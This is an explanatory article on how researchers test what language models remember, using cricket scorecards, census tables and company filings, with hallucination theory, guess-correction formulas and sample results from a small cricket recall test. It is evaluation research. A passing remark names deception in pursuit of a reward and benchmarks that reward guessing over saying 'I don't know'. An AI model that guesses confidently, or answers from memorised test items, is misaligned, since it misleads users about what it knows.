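# Testing what language models remember with box scores, census tables and financial filings

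## Recall, inference and confabulation

A large language model is a program that produces text after training on an enormous body of writing, which includes many numbers from sports scorecards, official statistics and company accounts. When asked for one of these numbers, a model will often answer without searching the web or consulting a document. Researchers use this to study what models retain from training. They turn the cells of a public table into questions and check the answers against the table. Working out where an answer came from is harder than checking it, because a remembered number looks the same as an invented one.

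On 3 November 2025 Bulgaria scored 125 runs against Cyprus in a minor twenty-over cricket match. *Can Frontier Models Recall Long-Tail Facts?* (ssp, 2026), a small test on a company blog, put 110 questions to three models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, including how many runs Bulgaria made in that match. A model without search can arrive at a number in three ways.

The scorecard may have been in the model's training data, and the model may reproduce the score through *parametric recall*, which means producing a fact from its trained parameters alone, with no search, document or tool. Or the model may have learned nothing about this match but a good deal about similar ones. It can then make an *informed guess*, an answer worked out from related knowledge, such as the typical range or last year's value, without the exact fact. The ten team totals in ssp's question set run from 33 to 171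 and average 120, so a model that answered "120" every time would be within five runs of Bulgaria's score. The remaining possibility is *confabulation*, a specific and fluent answer with no stored fact behind it, such as 143 on one attempt and perhaps 98 on the next. The border between guessing and confabulating is a little blurred, since even an invented cricket score usually looks like a cricket score, but relevant knowledge constrains a guess more than it does a confabulation.

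A correct answer can come from recall, inference or confabulation. In ten of ssp's questions, the model must say how many wickets a match's leading bowler took, and the answer is three in six of them. A model that always said "three" would score 60% on these questions without remembering any of the matches.

Wrong answers are just as ambiguous, because a model may remember a fact imperfectly rather than not at all. When ssp let one of the models search the web, it gave Bulgaria's score as 119, which was the team's total in an earlier match on the same day. That error came from a search, but recall can go wrong in the same way. In *NumLeak*, Kotawala (2026) trained a small open model on an invented series of monthly values, which it could have learned only from this training. After training the model on each value five times, Kotawala checked which of several candidate values it rated most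 probable for a given month. When the model didn't rate the true value highest, it usually chose the true value for an adjacent month instead, in 11 of 15 cases in one run and all 6 in another. The model had plainly learned something about the series but was imprecise about the dates.

The same experiment also showed that a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. In its best run at that level of exposure, the model rated the true value highest for 29 of 30 months, but when Kotawala simply asked for the number, it wrote the right one for only 5.

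Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found this on a larger scale with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two of them with the fact reversed (for example, asking for the band given the club where it first played, instead of the club given the band). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Letting the models reason in writing before they answered cut the failures to 11–12%. A model that reasons may deduce or guess a fact instead of recalling it, so Calderon and colleagues switched reasoning off when they tested for storage. Their facts also come from an encyclopedia, where most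 subjects are fairly prominent, so storage rates are probably lower for obscure records such as Bulgarian cricket scorecards.

### What training leaves in a model

The ambiguity follows from how models learn. A model's *weights*, also called parameters, are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. A long number generally takes up several tokens, so a model writes it in chunks, each depending on those before it. No one loads tables into the model directly, so if it retains a table's contents at all, it does so as a tendency to continue certain words with certain digits.

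This tendency can be seen in a model's token probabilities. Kotawala measured how widely OpenAI's GPT-5.4 spread its probability over the first two tokens of an answer, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss. Entropy averaged 0.21 bits for the monthly return of the US stock market above the risk-free rate, a widely published series. It rose to 0.78 bits for a more specialised series from the same data library, which the model recalled poorly, and to 1.14 bits for series that Kotawala had made up. The model still produced a number for nearly all the invented series.

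A model that can recall numbers stored in this way may still be unable to compare them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave market returns that had a 0.98 correlation with the true ones, but when Kotawala asked it which of two months had the higher return, it was right 52.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. *Distributional Readout*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, derives this from the training objective: predicting the next token rewards a sharp probability peak on each often-repeated value but does nothing to encode how the values relate to one another. The paper reports the same gap between recall and comparison in eleven models from five providers. Failing a comparison is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't stored the underlying numbers.

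Repetition matters because most facts appear only rarely in training text. These facts are called the *long tail*, and those in a table of minor cricket matches are especially rare. Anthropic's user tutorial, *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, describes model knowledge as solid on well-covered topics and thin on anything rare, recent or niche.

There is a mathematical reason to expect invention in the tail, and not merely silence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the idea that producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. Any model can then serve as a judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and as false otherwise. Try this judge on an even mixture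 of true statements and randomly chosen errors, and call its rate of misjudgement err_iiv, for "is it valid". The rate err at which the model itself generates errors then obeys

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. The middle term is small whenever wrong answers far outnumber right ones. In their running example, birthdays, each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. If training never supplied the date, the judge has no pattern to infer it from and can do little better than guess at random. Then err_iiv is close to one half, and the model's error rate on such statements is close to one. A related result covers facts that the training text mentions exactly once. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at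 least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

A model could avoid the bound by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would be a very poor model of ordinary text, which is what pretraining optimises. Later stages of training could teach it to decline more often. Kalai and colleagues think they mostly fail to, because the usual benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Like a birthday, a cricket score can't be derived from a rule, but its likely values fall in a much narrower range, so guesses are right more often.

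A model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing, also limits what it can recall. The cutoff can be gradual. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, a page of developer documentation, lists July 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data, but January 2025 as the date up to which its knowledge is most reliable. Of three newer models in Anthropic's *Models overview*, one has no gap between the two dates and the others have gaps of five months. One of those gaps runs from August 2025 to January 2026, a period that includes the Bulgaria match. The scorecard may or may not be in that model's training data, so a wrong answer from it would be hard to interpret.

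### Confabulation and hallucination

People often call a language model's false statements "hallucinations", a term Kalai and colleagues use for any plausible falsehood. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*), call answers that vary like this confabulations, a subset of hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed used to pick among probable tokens. They exclude consistent errors learned from wrong training data, deception in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.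 They argue that it is unhelpful to group these together because their causes differ. Since confabulated answers vary, their detection method asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning (which is trivial for numbers) and computes the entropy over the groups, with a high value warning of confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues define confabulation by behaviour, as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, whereas "no stored fact behind it" defines it by cause. The two definitions mostly cover the same answers, but not always. An invented number that happens to be right fits only the second. This can easily happen. In Farquhar and colleagues' own example, a model asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib names the correct one on some attempts and a near-identical wrong one on others. A model that knows nothing about a match may also answer "120" every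 time without recalling anything, while one that partly remembers the score may waver between 125 and 119. Repeating a question is therefore a good way to expose invention, but a consistent answer does not prove that the model has stored the fact.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two ideas, describing confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge and treating inconsistency as the result. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) use the term far more loosely in *Predictable Confabulations*, applying it to factual recall errors in general. They asked 38 models for scholarly references and found that many answers were real papers with the wrong year or journal. They concede that their score cannot always distinguish a corrupted memory of one paper from a chance resemblance to another.

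Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked models for the annual revenue of more than 17,000 US companies and labelled every figure that missed by 10% or more a "factual hallucination". Under this rule, a model that repeats last year's revenue succeeds if the company grew by 5% but hallucinates if it grew by 12%. The label is a reasonable measure of error, but it does not show how the model arrived at the number, so a hallucination rate on this definition is not comparable with a confabulation rate on Farquhar and colleagues' definition.

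### A test that needs contamination

*Contamination* is the presence of the tested facts in a model's training data. In most evaluations it ruins the result. A mathematics exam measures little if the model has already seen the answers, so test designers try to keep their questions off the web. A recall test, however, needs the facts to have been in the training data. If the Bulgaria scorecard was never there, a wrong answer is not evidence about the model's memory. The 110 matches in ssp's set run from November 2013 to January 2026. According to the write-up, some or all of them may have been in pretraining, since the point is to test whether the models can retrieve them.

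Testers therefore now have to establish contamination, usually without access to the training data, which most developers don't release. A long run of exact hits on numbers that nobody could guess shows that the table was in the training data. Misses are much weaker evidence that it was absent because, as the results of Kotawala and of Calderon and colleagues show, the model may have stored values that the question failed to elicit.

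How far a user can trust a number depends on whether the model recalled, inferred or confabulated it. A confabulated figure deserves no trust on any row of a table. An informed guess is most reliable on ordinary rows and fails on unusual ones, which are often the rows people ask about. For example, answering "120" works well for Bulgaria but is 87 runs too high for Samoa, who made 33 against France in March 2025.

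Economists have begun asking models to "forecast" inflation or share prices for past years to test how well they forecast. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, prove that this test cannot work for periods inside the training data, because once a model has seen the outcome, any forecast it gives is equally consistent with skill and with memory. *Recall Residualisation*, another ICML paper from 2026, estimates how much of the apparent skill is memory by asking each model for the historical values and then removing from its forecasts whatever those recalled values can account for. After this adjustment, correlations with the actual values fell from as high as 0.93 to 0.17 or less.

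## Why box scores, census tables and financial filings suit the test

A recall test needs questions that a model could hardly get right without remembering the answer. The answers to general-knowledge questions can often be guessed. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out that anyone who recognises a Swedish name can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". They re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had counted as known to GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, because it completed them correctly. In 510 cases the model had probably used a shortcut, such as the apparent nationality of a name. In 365 cases, which may overlap with the 510, the subject was so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact. *E-BERT* (2019) had already described the same flaw in LAMA, an early set of fill-in-the-blank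 facts, where the right answer was often also the best guess from the name.

Newer trivia sets are harder. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in late 2024, asks mostly about niche facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts its 4,326 questions down to a cleaner 1,000 and reports that 32.8% of the original questions ask for a date and 24.1% for a person's name. Some of the names are still guessable. One question asks which famous drummer opened a fish taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004, and there aren't many famous drummers. But nobody can say exactly how many there are, or how likely a model is to guess Travis Barker by chance, so it's unclear how much a right answer proves. With a column of numbers, a tester can estimate the chance of a lucky guess.

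### What a table provides

A table yields thousands of questions with the same wording, which is useful in a recall test. If the wording and the type of answer stay fixed, a difference in accuracy between two groups of rows must come from the rows themselves. Haas and colleagues wanted variety, so they thinned out near-duplicates such as SimpleQA's 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They also favoured questions that three leading models had all answered wrongly, which keeps a benchmark difficult but means its scores apply only to the questions in it. A tester with a table can draw rows at random and generalise the results to the rest of the table.

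Some rows are also far better known than others. Cricsheet's *Match Data*, a free archive of ball-by-ball cricket records, held 22,007 matches in June 2026. They include 904 Test matches, the longest and most prestigious form of the game, and a women's twenty-over match between Myanmar and Mongolia. The volunteer project Retrosheet has records of about 205,000 baseball games since 1901, according to *One site's mission to unearth baseball history*, an article on Major League Baseball's website. The 2010 US census produced more than 150 billion statistics, many of them on very small populations, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance* page. In finance, Shah and colleagues could ask the same revenue question about giant corporations and little-known companies.

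Obscure questions are hard to get in other ways. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked GPT-5 to write factual questions at several levels of obscurity. About 82% of them fell in the easiest two of seven levels, whatever level Li requested, because a model can't reliably write questions about facts it doesn't know. Li had to sample from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from academic records for the harder levels.

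The tables also keep growing. Cricsheet adds new matches, companies report every quarter, and the U.S. Census Bureau releases new population estimates each year between December and the following summer. Rows that appear after a model's knowledge cutoff act as a control group, because its answers about them can only be guesses. *Moneyball with LLMs* (2025), which tests how well models turn sports commentary into tables, splits its cricket matches this way, with those from January to May 2025 in one group and older ones in another.

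Many of the figures must also add up. In cricket, the batters' runs plus "extras" (runs not credited to any batter) equal the team's total. County populations add up to the state's population, and revenue minus costs equals profit. A tester can use these sums to catch mistakes in the answer key. SABR's *Retrosheet Creates New Discrepancy Files* describes how Retrosheet's volunteers did this with baseball's official records. For example, they checked that the strikeouts charged to one team's batters equalled those credited to the other team's pitchers.

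Addition can even give the correct score for a game that never took place. In *SportsMetrics*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) gave models the full commentary on basketball games but swapped some players between the teams, then added up the players' points to get the new scores. They were testing how well models read, and remembering the real game's final score did not help.

But cells can be wrong even when their sum is correct. Retrosheet's *Discrepancy File for New York Giants game of July 25, 1900* lists three runs batted in that the official record credits to Ginger Beaumont but that probably belong to his teammate Fred Clarke, who hit the home run. Moving them changes both players' figures but not their combined total. Sums also let a model work out cells it hasn't memorised. If it remembers a company's revenue and costs, it can subtract to get the profit. Only two of the three figures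 are independent, so a tester who asks for all three will overstate how much the model has memorised.

### Measuring how hard a cell is to guess

Suppose that a well-informed guesser who doesn't know a fact would still give the right value with probability *p*. The difficulty of the question, in bits, is then

difficulty = log₂(1/p)

Each additional bit halves the chance of guessing the answer correctly. The bits of independent questions add up, so guessing ten one-bit answers correctly is as hard as guessing one ten-bit answer.

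Asking who won an evenly matched game is worth one bit, because *p* is 1/2. The question is worth less on average if one side is a strong favourite. Asking for the leading bowler's wicket count is worth about 0.7 bits, because always answering "three" scores 60% on ssp's set.

An innings total is much harder to guess. Because some totals are likelier than others, the natural measure of difficulty is entropy, the expected value of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each total. If totals in some format follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ whole runs, the entropy is about log₂(4.13σ). For a standard deviation of 30 runs, that is log₂(124), or about 7 bits. Always guessing the most common total would be right about once in 75 attempts, which is slightly better than the entropy suggests. Even so, the chance of getting three unrelated totals exactly right this way is about one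 in 420,000.

If the order of magnitude is known, a company's revenue to three significant figures has 900 possible answers, from 100 to 999. If all are equally likely, the difficulty is log₂(900), or about 9.8 bits. Company sizes are spread more evenly on a logarithmic scale, so low leading digits are more common, but this only reduces the difficulty to about 9.5 bits.

Li uses the same reasoning to define an incompressible fact. It consists of an entity, an attribute and a value, such as a university, its founding year and 1887, and the value can't be derived, computed or inferred from other known facts or from regularities in language. A model has to store such facts explicitly, so Li can use its recall of them to estimate its size. Li concedes that no fact is perfectly incompressible. A founding year almost certainly lies between about 1500 and 2025, which leaves some 500 candidates,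 or about 9 bits. That figure is probably a little high, because it treats all those years as equally likely, and a football club is far more likely to date from 1900 than from 1600.

The number of bits depends on what the guesser already knows. Suppose a company had revenue of $5.00 billion last year, and growth for such companies has a standard deviation of 10%. At three significant figures, revenue moves in steps of $10 million, so the standard deviation is 50 steps and the difficulty falls from about 10 bits to 7.7. Exact population counts remain harder to guess. A five-digit county population has 90,000 possible values, or 16.5 bits. For someone who knows that the county had 50,000 residents last year, and that such counties typically change by about 1%, the difficulty is still about 11 bits. By contrast, a national fertility rate between 1.0 and 7.0, given to one decimal place, carries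 at most 6 bits.

The scoring rule can remove most of this difficulty. A *tolerance band* is the margin of error within which a numeric answer counts as correct. Under Shah and colleagues' 10% band, a single guess at a revenue of known order of magnitude succeeds about 9% of the time, so the question is worth only 3.5 bits. For the company with $5.00 billion last year, repeating that figure would succeed about two times in three if average growth is near zero. That reduces the original 10 bits to about half a bit, so a right answer is almost no evidence of recall.

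A table makes such calculations possible because its other rows show how the values are distributed. The three domains compare as follows.

| Property | Box scores | Census tables | Financial filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact answer per cell | Usually, in modern matches; less so in old ones | One per release, but later releases revise it | One per filing, but later filings may restate it |
| Thousands of identical questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
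| Range of prominence | Test matches to Myanmar v Mongolia | Whole countries to single city blocks | Giant corporations to tiny listed firms |
| Hard to deduce | Totals yes; winners and wicket counts no | Exact counts yes; rounded rates less so | Only if scored strictly, as last year's figure is a good guide |
| Basis for estimating guesses | Other matches in the same format | Earlier years and similar places | Earlier years and similar companies |
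| New rows | Almost daily | Yearly | Quarterly |
| Sums that must agree | Batters' runs plus extras give the team total | Counties give the state total | Revenue less costs gives profit |

Cricket totals and population counts are the hardest to guess. Company accounts are the most predictable from one year to the next, so they need the strictest scoring. All three domains do worst on having a single exact answer, which one would expect to be their greatest strength.

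### Cells with more than one answer

A vague question about a cell can have several right answers. Bulgaria played twice on 3 November 2025, so a question that gave only the team and the date would have two. Li found that about 12% of the Wikidata questions at the three most obscure levels identified their subject by an ambiguous name, such as "Putnam" without a state. To solve this, Li added a detail from another field of the database, such as the country, region or year. The opponent and start time would identify a match, and a stock exchange ticker would identify a company.

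Fiscal years cause similar confusion. Walmart's fiscal 2025 ended on 31 January 2025, so most of it fell in calendar 2024, and "Walmart's revenue in 2024" could mean either fiscal 2024 or fiscal 2025. Companies also restate past accounts, for example after correcting an error or selling a division, so the revenue for one year can differ between that year's annual report and the next. A precise question therefore has to name the filing as well as the year.

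Census figures change on a schedule. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Updates to the Data and Methodology Used to Produce Population Estimates* (2026) explains that each yearly set of estimates, called a *vintage*, revises the whole series back to the last census. A county's population in July 2015 thus appeared in six vintages, from 2015 to 2020, and again in the bureau's "intercensal" estimates, which adjusted the decade's figures to fit the 2020 census. The county could therefore have up to seven different official figures for that month. The bureau's *Population and Housing Unit Estimates Tables* page warns users not to combine data from different vintages, and a tester who did so would also find that the sums no longer agreed.

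To protect privacy in the 2020 census, the U.S. Census Bureau added random noise to many of its counts, then adjusted them so that county populations still sum to the state total. Some inconsistencies remain by design, such as places with more households than people. The Population Reference Bureau's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census* notes that state populations carry no noise. The noise matters less for a recall test than for demographic research, because the published count is the right answer even if it isn't the true number of residents, and nobody can deduce random noise from general knowledge.

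Recent sports records are mostly more reliable, but official figures for older games can be wrong. SABR stresses that "official" is a claim of authority and doesn't guarantee accuracy. Retrosheet's file for the 1922 National League season lists 1,223 discrepancies between the official record and its own. In 356 of them, the official figure must be wrong because it implies something impossible, such as a team with two second basemen and no shortstop. In the other 867, both versions are plausible and Retrosheet thinks its own is better. A model trained on both records may have learned either number.

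Official sources can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. For *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about official statistics for Nigeria and then for all 54 African countries. They found that the World Bank's fertility rates differ from those in national health surveys, so they took each indicator from a single source for all countries, fetching the figures by program to avoid copying errors. Using a single source makes the answer key consistent, but a model that gives the other source's figure will still be marked wrong. The Nigerian set also relies heavily on one survey report, which is the source for 81 of its 100 questions. A model that had memorised that report could answer most of the set, so those 81 questions are much weaker evidence than questions about 81 unrelated facts would be.

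It is hard to say how common such conflicts are. While cleaning SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues dropped 145 of 1,218 questions, about 12%, because they were ambiguous or their sources disagreed. For numbers, they required all sources to be within 5% of the original answer. The problem seems worse for obscure facts. When Li checked a varied batch of obscure Wikidata facts against other websites, between 33% and 46% failed the check.

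### What a single answer key misses

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built a benchmark called ElephantBench entirely from such conflicts. They searched web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, on the theory that rare facts survive there, and looked for pairs of pages that gave incompatible answers to the same question. An AI agent then looked for independent support for both answers, and human reviewers checked the results. The benchmark has 1,094 questions, but they come from only 402 conflicts, so it is less varied than its size suggests.

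The models had no search or documents, and were instructed to give every value they remembered if they recalled that reputable sources disagreed. The best of the 32 models, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave both answers 52.4% of the time, gave only one 45.3% of the time, and failed 2.4% of the time. If a conventional key with one answer per question had held the other value each time Kimi K3 gave only one, the model would have been marked wrong on nearly half the questions despite giving independently supported answers. That is the worst case, on questions chosen because their sources conflict, but it shows how much a score can depend on which source the tester picked.

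Some of the conflicts are the kind that turn up in tables. News reports gave either 78 or 80 votes in favour at the first reading of New Zealand's 2012 marriage bill, and none of the 32 models mentioned both. But 30 models gave both 50 million and 100 million for deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic, where the range of estimates is well known. On average, models did best on conflicts that came from different ways of measuring or estimating something, giving both answers 38.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% for plain disagreements between reports.

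Pan and colleagues interpret a single answer as incomplete memory, but in some cases it may reflect a judgement about which source is right. One small model had evidently learned two dates for Marilyn Monroe's death, because it gave both 4 and 5 August when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it gave only 5 August and denied that any reputable source gave another date.

However, the model's choice between two values is related to how many documents support each one. Pan and colleagues counted these documents in a large web collection. When support for the less common answer was one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale, models were about 15 percentage points more likely to give both answers. When the more common answer had more support, the main difference was that models more often gave just one. These are correlations, and the collection is only a stand-in for the models'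 undisclosed training data. But they suggest that a model tends to repeat the figure that appears on more pages, which may not be the latest or most official one.

A tester can allow for this by keeping every published value in the answer key and recording which one the model gives. Accepting more values makes a cell easier to guess, but this matters little if the cell was hard to begin with. Accepting any of seven values instead of one makes a lucky guess at most about seven times as likely, which lowers the difficulty by no more than 2.8 bits. A county population with 11 bits of difficulty would keep at least 8, whereas a national fertility rate with 6 could drop to about 3.

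## Turning a table into questions: cricket scorecards

Two small experiments on the same company blog show how the choice of questions determines what a recall test can measure. The first is corvi.careers' *Measuring LLM Hallucinations in Stats-Rich Domains (Cricket T20)*, from August 2025, and the second is ssp's cricket test from July 2026. Each has about a hundred questions, too few to support general claims about language models. But the 2026 write-up includes its code, questions and answers, so it makes a good worked example.

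### From match files to 110 questions

ssp's script selected the twenty-over internationals in Cricsheet's match files in which neither side was a "full member" of cricket's governing body. The 12 full members are the sport's leading nations, such as India and Australia. That left 3,150 matches between sides like Botswana, Bhutan and Luxembourg.

For each match, the script writes every question that the file can answer. The questions are of 11 types:

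- who won the coin toss before the match, whether they chose to bat or field first, and who won the match
- the winning margin, in runs if the winners batted first or in wickets (batters not yet dismissed) if they batted second, which makes two types
- one team's total, and both teams' combined total
- the name of the top scorer, and how many runs a named top scorer made
- the name of the bowler with the most wickets (dismissals), and how many wickets a named leading bowler took

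The script works out the answers from the ball-by-ball record. It adds up the runs, leaves out tie-break overs, and doesn't credit bowlers with dismissals that aren't theirs, such as run-outs. If two players tie for most runs, either name counts as correct.

A typical match yields 11 questions, so the pool must have held more than 30,000. The script drew ten of each type at random, half from women's matches and half from men's, and never took two from the same match. A model that had memorized one scorecard could therefore gain only one point from it. But with only ten questions per type, a model that gets six right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

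Every question gives the teams, date and venue. Five of the question types also list the possible answers, with two options for toss and match results and all 22 players for questions that ask for a name. The other six types require an exact whole number. Players appear under their scorecard names, such as "A Gbla" or "SJ Bryce", which may differ from the names used in match reports. Cricsheet uses 8,801 name variations to match the 18,140 people in its register across sources. A model could have learned a player's score under a full name but fail to connect it with the initials.

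ssp put the questions to five models in two ways. In one condition, the prompt told the model not to guess and allowed *abstention*, meaning that it could decline to answer. The other was *forced recall*, in which the model must always give its best answer. The required answer format enforced this, because it no longer accepted a blank. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also answered the questions with web search. ssp ran each condition once, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

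### Coverage, accuracy and errors

A model that may abstain needs more than one score. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers. *Accuracy when answered* is the share of those answers that are right. *Errors per 100 questions* counts wrong answers against all the questions asked, including those the model declined:

errors per 100 = 100 × coverage × (1 − accuracy when answered)

The results of the two tests, without search unless stated, were as follows.

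| Test and model | Answered | Right | Coverage | Accuracy when answered | Errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, abstention allowed (110 questions) | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 | 16 | 34.5% | 42.1% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34 | 15 | 30.9% | 44.1% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 15 | 15.5% | 88.2% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |
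| 2026, forced recall (110 questions) | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 110 | 30 | 100% | 27.3% | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 110 | 32 | 100% | 29.1% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 110 | 40 | 100% | 36.4% | 63.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 110 | 27 | 100% | 24.5% | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 110 | 26 | 100% | 23.6% | 76.4 |
| 2026, web search (110 questions) | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 98 | 95.5% | 93.3% | 6.4 |
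| 2025, abstention allowed (100 questions) | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 27 | 35% | 77.1% | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37 | 14 | 37% | 37.8% | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 2 | 5% | 40.0% | 3 |

Each measure is misleading by itself. GPT-5 mini made three errors per 100 questions, but it answered only five of every 100. Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, got no more questions right than Luna when both could abstain, but Luna made eleven times as many errors.

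Haas and colleagues follow the original SimpleQA in using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy when answered. It equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of questions asked and questions answered. Sol's F1 rose from 23.6% when it could abstain to 36.4% when it had to answer, although its wrong answers also rose, from 2 to 70. F1 is a reasonable summary if a wrong answer does little harm, but it is a poor guide to recall on questions that are easy to guess.

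Luna's score with search is a check on the questions rather than a measure of memory, since Luna could look the answers up. It agreed with the answer key on 98 of 110 questions, so most of the questions must be clear enough to answer and most of the key must match what other sources report. Without that check, a low recall score could be the result of unclear questions or errors in the key.

Comparing the two years is harder because the questions differed. GPT-5 got 27 of 100 right in 2025 and Sol got 15 of 110 a year later, but this doesn't show that the newer model remembers less cricket. The 2025 questions came from Cricsheet's twenty-over files generally, with no stated exclusion of the leading nations, so they probably included better-known matches. The 2025 test also had no questions about how many wickets a bowler took. corvi.careers concluded from it that models can't realistically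 memorise the long tail, but 100 mixed questions are far from enough to establish that. Its figures also contain a small inconsistency. It reports that a model with search answered 96% of questions and got 88% right, which implies 91.7% accuracy when it answered, but the table gives 90.8%.

### Correcting for guesses

Thirty of the 2026 questions have two options, so tossing a coin would get about 15 of them right. To allow for this, suppose a model recalls a share r of the answers and guesses the rest, and that each guess succeeds with probability g. Its observed accuracy a is the recalled share plus the lucky part of the remainder:

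a = r + (1 − r)g

Solving for r gives

r = (a − g) / (1 − g)

A model that scores 60% on two-option questions would thus have recalled (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 20%, of the answers. If a test mixes questions with different values of g, the formula can use the average g. The result is then an average recall rate that gives more weight to questions that are harder to guess.

Examiners have long used the same correction on students. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the corrected score as the number of right answers minus W/(C − 1), where W is the number of wrong answers and C is the number of choices per question. When students answer every question, this is the formula above with g set to 1/C. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models understand audiovisual art, applies the correction to each multiple-choice question.

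Frary calls the name "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer. The formula assumes that a student either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all the choices. Students can often rule some choices out, and the formula doesn't remove all they gain by guessing among the rest. In Frary's example, a student doesn't know the answers to 15 four-choice questions but can eliminate one wrong choice on each. If the student guesses among the remaining three, they should get five right and ten wrong, which is still worth 1⅔ points after the correction.

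A language model knows a lot about cricket in general, so g should reflect what an informed guesser could do. The table below gives one illustrative set of assumptions for ssp's 110 questions. A cricket expert might change several of these assumptions.

| Type of question | Questions | Right by blind guessing | Right by informed guessing | How the informed guesser answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss winner | 10 | 5 | 5 | Either side |
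| Toss decision | 10 | 5 | 6 | "Field" |
| Match winner | 10 | 5 | 8 | The stronger side |
| Name of top scorer or top wicket-taker | 20 | 1.1 | 3 | One of about seven likely players |
| Leading bowler's wickets | 10 | 0 | 5 | Usually "three" |
| Margin in wickets | 10 | 0 | 2 | A common margin, such as six or eight |
| Margin in runs, team total, top score, combined total | 40 | 0 | 1 | A typical number |
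| Total | 110 | 16.1 | 30 | |

For the wicket counts, "three" is the right answer six times, but the table counts only five hits for it. The questions don't say that the named bowler was the best in the match, so a guesser could only suspect it from being asked about him. The figure for wicket margins is an average, because "eight" is right three times out of ten and "seven" is never right.

The assumption that the stronger side wins eight times in ten has some support from football. *WorldCupArena* (2026) collected models' forecasts of 2026 World Cup matches, which no model could have remembered. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly predicted 68.4% of results from standard background information and 70.7% when it could search. Football matches can be drawn, which adds a third possible result, and mismatches like Hong Kong against the Maldives are rarer at a World Cup. Where betting odds exist, they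 would be a better basis than a round number. *WorldCup Arena* (2026), a separate project on the same tournament, uses them as the standard models have to beat.

### Do 26, 27 or 40 right answers show recall?

With blind guessing as the baseline, the correction suggests that Claude Opus 5 recalled 11% of the answers, Claude Sonnet 5 recalled 12% and Sol 25%. With the informed baseline of 30 right answers, the estimates are −5% and −4% for the two Claude models, zero for Luna, 2.5% for Terra and 12.5% for Sol. The share of recalled facts can't actually be negative, so the figures below zero mean that the Claude models did slightly worse than the imagined guesser, either by chance or because they are less skilled at guessing. Their 26 and 27 right answers are therefore not evidence of recall.

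Luck is a less likely explanation for Sol's score of 40. Under the same assumptions, luck would typically move a guesser's score by about four questions either way, and a guesser would reach 40 less than 1% of the time. However, this depends on the baseline. A guesser good enough to average 35 would reach 40 about one time in eight. On the other hand, the Claude models' average score of 26.5 may be closer to what guessing achieves on these questions, and using it as the baseline raises Sol's estimated recall to about 16%. Sol probably did remember something, but its total score isn't enough to determine how much.

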